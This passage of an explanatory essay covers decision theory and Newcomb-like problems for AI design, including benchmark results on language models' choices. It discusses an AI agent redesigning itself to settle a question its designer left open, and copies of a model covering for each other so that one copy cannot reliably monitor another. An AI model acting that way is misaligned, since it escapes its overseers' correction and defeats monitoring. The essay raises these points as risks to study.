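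This is a practical drawback, but it doesn't show that CDT is wrong about the act. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the moon is hollow, you would have a good reason to acquire the belief but no more evidence for it than before. A causal decision theorist can view a one-boxing disposition the same way.

### Predictions made before the agent existed

A designer who follows CDT would not build an agent that always takes one box. Suppose she finishes an agent on Monday that will face two Newcomb problems. One predictor will inspect the agent on Tuesday. The other made its forecast on Sunday, after studying the designer and her plans. Both are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever design she chooses.

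| Design | Winnings from Tuesday's predictor | Winnings from Sunday's predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box in both problems | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Takes one box only if the prediction came after Monday | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes in both problems | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |

A follower of EDT would build the first agent. A follower of CDT would build the second, because nothing she does on Monday can change what the predictor put in the box on Sunday, and an agent that takes only that box will give up $1,000. She is facing Newcomb's problem herself, choosing between designs instead of boxes. FDT would agree with EDT here if the predictor had modelled her reasoning.

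So the theories still disagree when we evaluate designs instead of acts, but only about cases where the prediction was made before the design could influence it. The same distinction applies to dilemmas between similar agents. If the designer builds two agents from one plan, CDT gives her a reason to make them cooperate with each other, because her choice of plan determines what both will do. It gives her no such reason to make them cooperate with a similar agent that a rival finished last year, unless that agent can inspect hers and respond accordingly.

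An agent of the second kind also has to know when each prediction was made and what it was based on. Anyone who could give it a false date could make it take the other option.

### A disposition pays only in some surroundings

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best everywhere. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or only to followers of EDT. Their claim for FDT therefore covers only fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

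Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, and one of their examples shows why it is hard to give one. Someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows FDT and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The original agent always loses this game, while followers of other theories may win it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is unfair to the original, and that its result should be compared with how a follower of CDT would do if the copy were of that follower instead. They don't know a principled way to convert every unfair problem into its counterpart for another theory.

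A designer can't ensure that her agent meets only fair problems, and a blackmail case shows how much an agent's results can depend on whom it meets. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes a blackmailer with a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent can stop it. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Agents that follow CDT or EDT pay once the program is running, because losing $1,000 is better than losing a million, and this makes them worth blackmailing. An agent that follows FDT refuses to pay, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly doesn't run the program against it.

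Suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability q. On average,

a payer loses $1,000

a refuser loses q × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better disposition as long as q is below one in a thousand. But an agent that refuses after receiving the letter gives up $1,000,000 to save $1,000. And if the blackmailer makes no predictions and runs the program on everyone, refusers lose the million every time. The designer therefore needs to know how many blackmailers can predict what her agent will do, which she can't learn from a decision theory or a survey of intuitions.

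### Overseers and rewards

Yudkowsky and Soares had artificial agents in mind from the start. Programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, so they should often face problems like Newcomb's, with each other or with the programmers who plan around their behaviour. In one example, ten agents must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If all ten follow CDT and know that the others do too, each votes only if it is already convinced that the other nine will. Agents that follow FDT vote, because each recognizes that the others reason as it does.

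Designers who have chosen a decision theory still have to get a machine to follow it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, separates the philosophical question of which theory is right from the engineering question of how to implement a given theory. An approval-directed agent, for example, picks whichever act it expects an overseer to score most highly, so a decision theory could enter in two places, the agent's reasoning and the overseer's.

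Newcomb's problem shows how the overseer's decision theory and the agent's can interact. If the overseer scores the act as soon as she sees it, before anyone opens the closed box, the act causes the score. EDT and CDT agents will then both do whatever she approves of, so the choice depends on her theory. If she instead waits until the box is open and scores the agent by the money, the two agents choose differently. The EDT agent takes one box, because it expects a score of 990,000 from one box and 11,000 from both. The CDT agent takes both, because its act can't affect the contents. The choice then depends on the agent's own theory, even if the overseer is a convinced one-boxer.

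Reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever has earned it rewards, raises a similar difficulty. Many such systems estimate the average reward for each act and favour the act with the higher estimate. If the predictor predicts each separate choice with 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the system learns to take one box.

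But suppose the predictor knows only how often the system takes one box, and fills the closed box equally often. A system that takes one box 90 per cent of the time then finds the million 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice it makes. Its one-box rounds average $900,000 and its two-box rounds $901,000, so it learns to take both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the system ends up with $1,000 a round. It never learns from experience that one-boxing would have paid better.

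Mathematically, learners of this kind can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one under which every act they take is the best available given that they follow the policy. In some Newcomb-like settings they never settle. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that neither standard theory accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

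Developers could unintentionally push a language model towards CDT in the same way by training it against copies of itself. Suppose two players each earn 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. The model makes 16 attempts, cooperating in 12 of them, and the training scores each attempt by its average result against the other 15. A cooperating attempt meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages about 0.47 points. A defecting attempt meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 1.6. Training that reinforces above-average attempts therefore favours defection until every copy defects and scores zero.

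After 70 steps of such training, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. The dilemmas were designed to produce this effect with little training, and ordinary training seldom looks like this. Still, the result shows that rewarding a model's behaviour in games can change what it says about philosophy.

### How current models answer

The main evidence about language models comes from a set of multiple-choice questions, now known as DTBench, that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 537 questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, such as questions about what CDT would recommend in a given case, and random guessing would get 40 per cent of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own attitude, for example whether to take one box. Oesterheld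 and colleagues found that models that did better on the first kind of question sided with EDT more often on the second.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same correlation among the company's recent models. Both scores also rise when a model uses more computation to answer. Anthropic mentions arguments that reinforcement learning could favour CDT, but its more capable models have moved away from CDT on this test.

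"Siding with EDT" may be a misleading description, because EDT and FDT agree on most of the questions. At its highest effort setting, Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its answers. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which the model had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it gave FDT's answer in ten of those.

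Those 12 answers suggest a preference for FDT over EDT, but the model itself decided what FDT recommended, and no expert checked. The answers are also hard to interpret. In a variant of the termite letter, with a scandal in place of the termites, Mythos 5 recognized the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue for refusing to pay, and gave that as the expected answer. Repeating a remembered answer doesn't show what the model would choose if the stakes were real. Anthropic accepts that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answers.

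The FDT explanation fits an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, less well. In a reply to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post about that model's system card, Emery Cooper, who works on the benchmark, counted the questions on which the model did not fully side with EDT. There were 17, leaving aside questions that mixed in other issues. Cooper thinks that EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so a hidden preference for FDT can't explain why the model departed from EDT on those. FDT disagrees with the ordinary version of EDT on only three, and on one of those only because the question refers to EDT by name.

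The questions that Cooper set aside also lower a model's EDT score. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that the program it was asked to check will learn to behave as CDT recommends. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but a follower of EDT might also say no simply because the programmer hadn't asked about decision theory.

Simpler tests put the problem to chatbots directly. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a 2025 blog post, found that every model it tested took one box. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* repeated the test in early 2026 on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with the same result. (A "thirder" holds one of the positions in an unrelated puzzle about probability.) Six of the seven also said they would smoke in the smoking lesion case, and the other declined to give a personal answer. FDT recommends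 taking one box and smoking, but so does EDT if the tickle defence works. Each model answered the questions in a single conversation, so its earlier answers may have influenced its later ones.

The second post also changed the stakes, replacing the million with $1,001. Only DeepSeek's and Kimi's models switched to both boxes. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, EDT's values are

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

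V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $2,001 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,010.01

FDT gives the same values, so all three theories recommend taking both boxes unless the predictor is right more than 99.95 per cent of the time. Claude compared a sure $1,001 with a sure $1,000, which makes sense only if the predictor is practically perfect. Grok calculated roughly $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, but still took one box, apparently because it was following the rule "take one box" rather than the theory that usually supports it.

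Brian Tomasik had suggested the new sum, thinking it would show whether people one-box because they are unsure about decision theory and have more to gain if one-boxing is right. But a convinced follower of EDT may also switch to two boxes at these sums. Half a million against a million would be a better test, because EDT still clearly favours one box at 99 per cent accuracy, while someone who is hedging may take both.

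Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, looked at choices in games instead of opinions. They put nine models in a prisoner's dilemma and gave each a score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar the other player was. They collected ten choices at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the scores, the models differed a good deal:

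| Model | Choices as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated from some point between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaked at 70% of choices when the score was 80%, then fell to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score, including 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its choices at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation |

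The six models in the first row behaved roughly as EDT recommends, and GPT 5.4 mini roughly as CDT recommends. Their written reasoning mostly fits this behaviour. Every model usually aimed to do well for itself. References to the players' shared reasoning were more common at higher scores, while concern for the two players' joint welfare was rare throughout.

Kundu and colleagues capture this behaviour in a formal rule. Let b be the chance that the other player would change its move in the same way if you changed yours. Mutual cooperation is then stable if neither player gains by defecting, given that the other would follow with probability b. In Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma against a copy, where cooperating earns each player M, this requires

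M ≥ bK + (1 − b)(M + K)

which simplifies to b ≥ K/M, or one in a thousand. In Shafir and Tversky's typical game, with 75 points for mutual cooperation and 85 for a lone defector, b has to be at least 18 per cent. With b at zero the rule gives the standard game-theoretic result that both players defect, and with b at one it treats them as exact copies.

The models were much worse at judging whether a score meant anything. They cooperated almost equally often whatever the score was based on, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the instructions described the same measure as difference instead of similarity. An evidential reasoner should care whether the evidence is good, so these models were at best applying EDT's formula without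 checking whether the score was good evidence.

### Four policies for a designer

A designer could train an agent to give the answers that people give, but she would need a stable human answer to the problem the agent will face. Greene and colleagues' two experiments produced opposite majorities, so an agent trained to copy the majority would take one box or two depending on which questionnaire the designer had used. She would also have little data on unusual stakes, since published experiments haven't varied the sums while keeping everything else fixed.

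Even a reliable human answer might not suit the agent. If people take one box because they half-believe that their choice affects the money, an agent with accurate beliefs would be copying the result of a mistake. Most people would apparently take both boxes if they could see the million, but an agent that predictably did the same would seldom find the million there.

Today's language models already follow this policy to some extent, because they learn from human writing. But the writing on Newcomb's problem comes largely from philosophers and from forums such as LessWrong, and the majority view differs between the two groups. A small change in the prompt can affect which group a model follows. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but took only one box when prompted to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

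Implementing a single theory avoids the need for a human consensus. The designer needs an exact statement of the theory and a way of making the agent follow it, and she has to accept its worst advice. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate CDT's bad advice with a version of "Death in Damascus". Death can foresee perfectly where you will be tomorrow and will meet you there. You can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 on fleeing to Aleppo, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which would give you an even chance of escape. A follower of CDT turns it down because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whichever city she thinks Death is less likely to visit already seems to offer her at least an even chance.

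EDT has trouble with an easier decision. You can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes you do the opposite of what you would have done, and you then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If you know you nearly always take the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit you, so EDT recommends the $1. FDT avoids both mistakes, but for each new problem somebody still has to decide what depends on the agent's algorithm, and a small change in the description could alter the answer. An FDT agent would also turn down an extra $1,000 even when it can see the million, which Schwarz thinks is irrational.

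An agent that relies on a single decision theory also ignores the chance that the theory is wrong. If it were certain of CDT, for example, it would risk losing a million doses of a cure to gain a stick of gum.

Hedging deals with that problem, but the designer has to assign a credence to each theory and measure what is at stake on a common scale. She can hedge when choosing a design or build an agent that does its own hedging. Choosing a design is easy if the predictions have not yet been made, since EDT and CDT both recommend building a one-boxer by a margin of $979,000. Her uncertainty matters only for predictions already made, where even a very small credence in EDT is enough to favour one-boxing at the usual sums.

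An agent that does its own hedging between decision theories is easier to manipulate, because whoever describes the prize can change its decision. Suppose it gives EDT a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor and a sure $1,000, it will still take one box if it believes the other prize is a little over $1 trillion. It therefore needs some limit on how much promises of enormous prizes can influence its decision.

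An agent's credences matter even more when the agent is copied. In MacAskill and colleagues' problem about doses of a cure, someone with 1 per cent credence in EDT needed 1,025 weakly correlated strangers before hedging favoured one box. Exact copies of a program are much more strongly correlated. If each copy faces the same problem and cares equally about everyone's lives, each adds the full 8.8 lives to EDT's side, and 11 other copies are enough. A designer who gave a widely used system even a small credence in EDT would in practice have built an agent that follows EDT in problems of this kind.

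The remaining policy is to leave the matter open until people understand it better. This requires the designer to keep the agent correctable, stop it from settling the question for itself, and keep measuring how it chooses. Doing nothing isn't enough, because training on games can move a model towards CDT and training on text can move it towards one-boxing. A particular risk is that a CDT agent will redesign itself. If it can do so and expects to meet predictors, it has a reason to change as soon as possible into an agent that takes one box only when the prediction is made after the change. That would make permanent a distinction between earlier and later predictions that its designer wanted to think about. Preventing the change also has a drawback, since the agent will lose money to any predictor it meets in the meantime.

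An agent with no settled view will also respond to whatever the prompt emphasizes, as the models did with meaningless similarity scores. To measure how it chooses, researchers therefore need to ask the same question in many wordings and with many different stakes, stating the correct causal facts each time.

A designer might not want the disposition that earns the agent most. Anthropic tests its models because those inclined towards EDT might cooperate with copies of themselves without communicating. This could help other agents to work with them, but it could also make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. Two copies that cover for each other may both do well in their own dilemma but harm whoever is relying on the monitor. The designer therefore has to decide which of an agent's dilemmas she wants it to win before she can choose between these policies.
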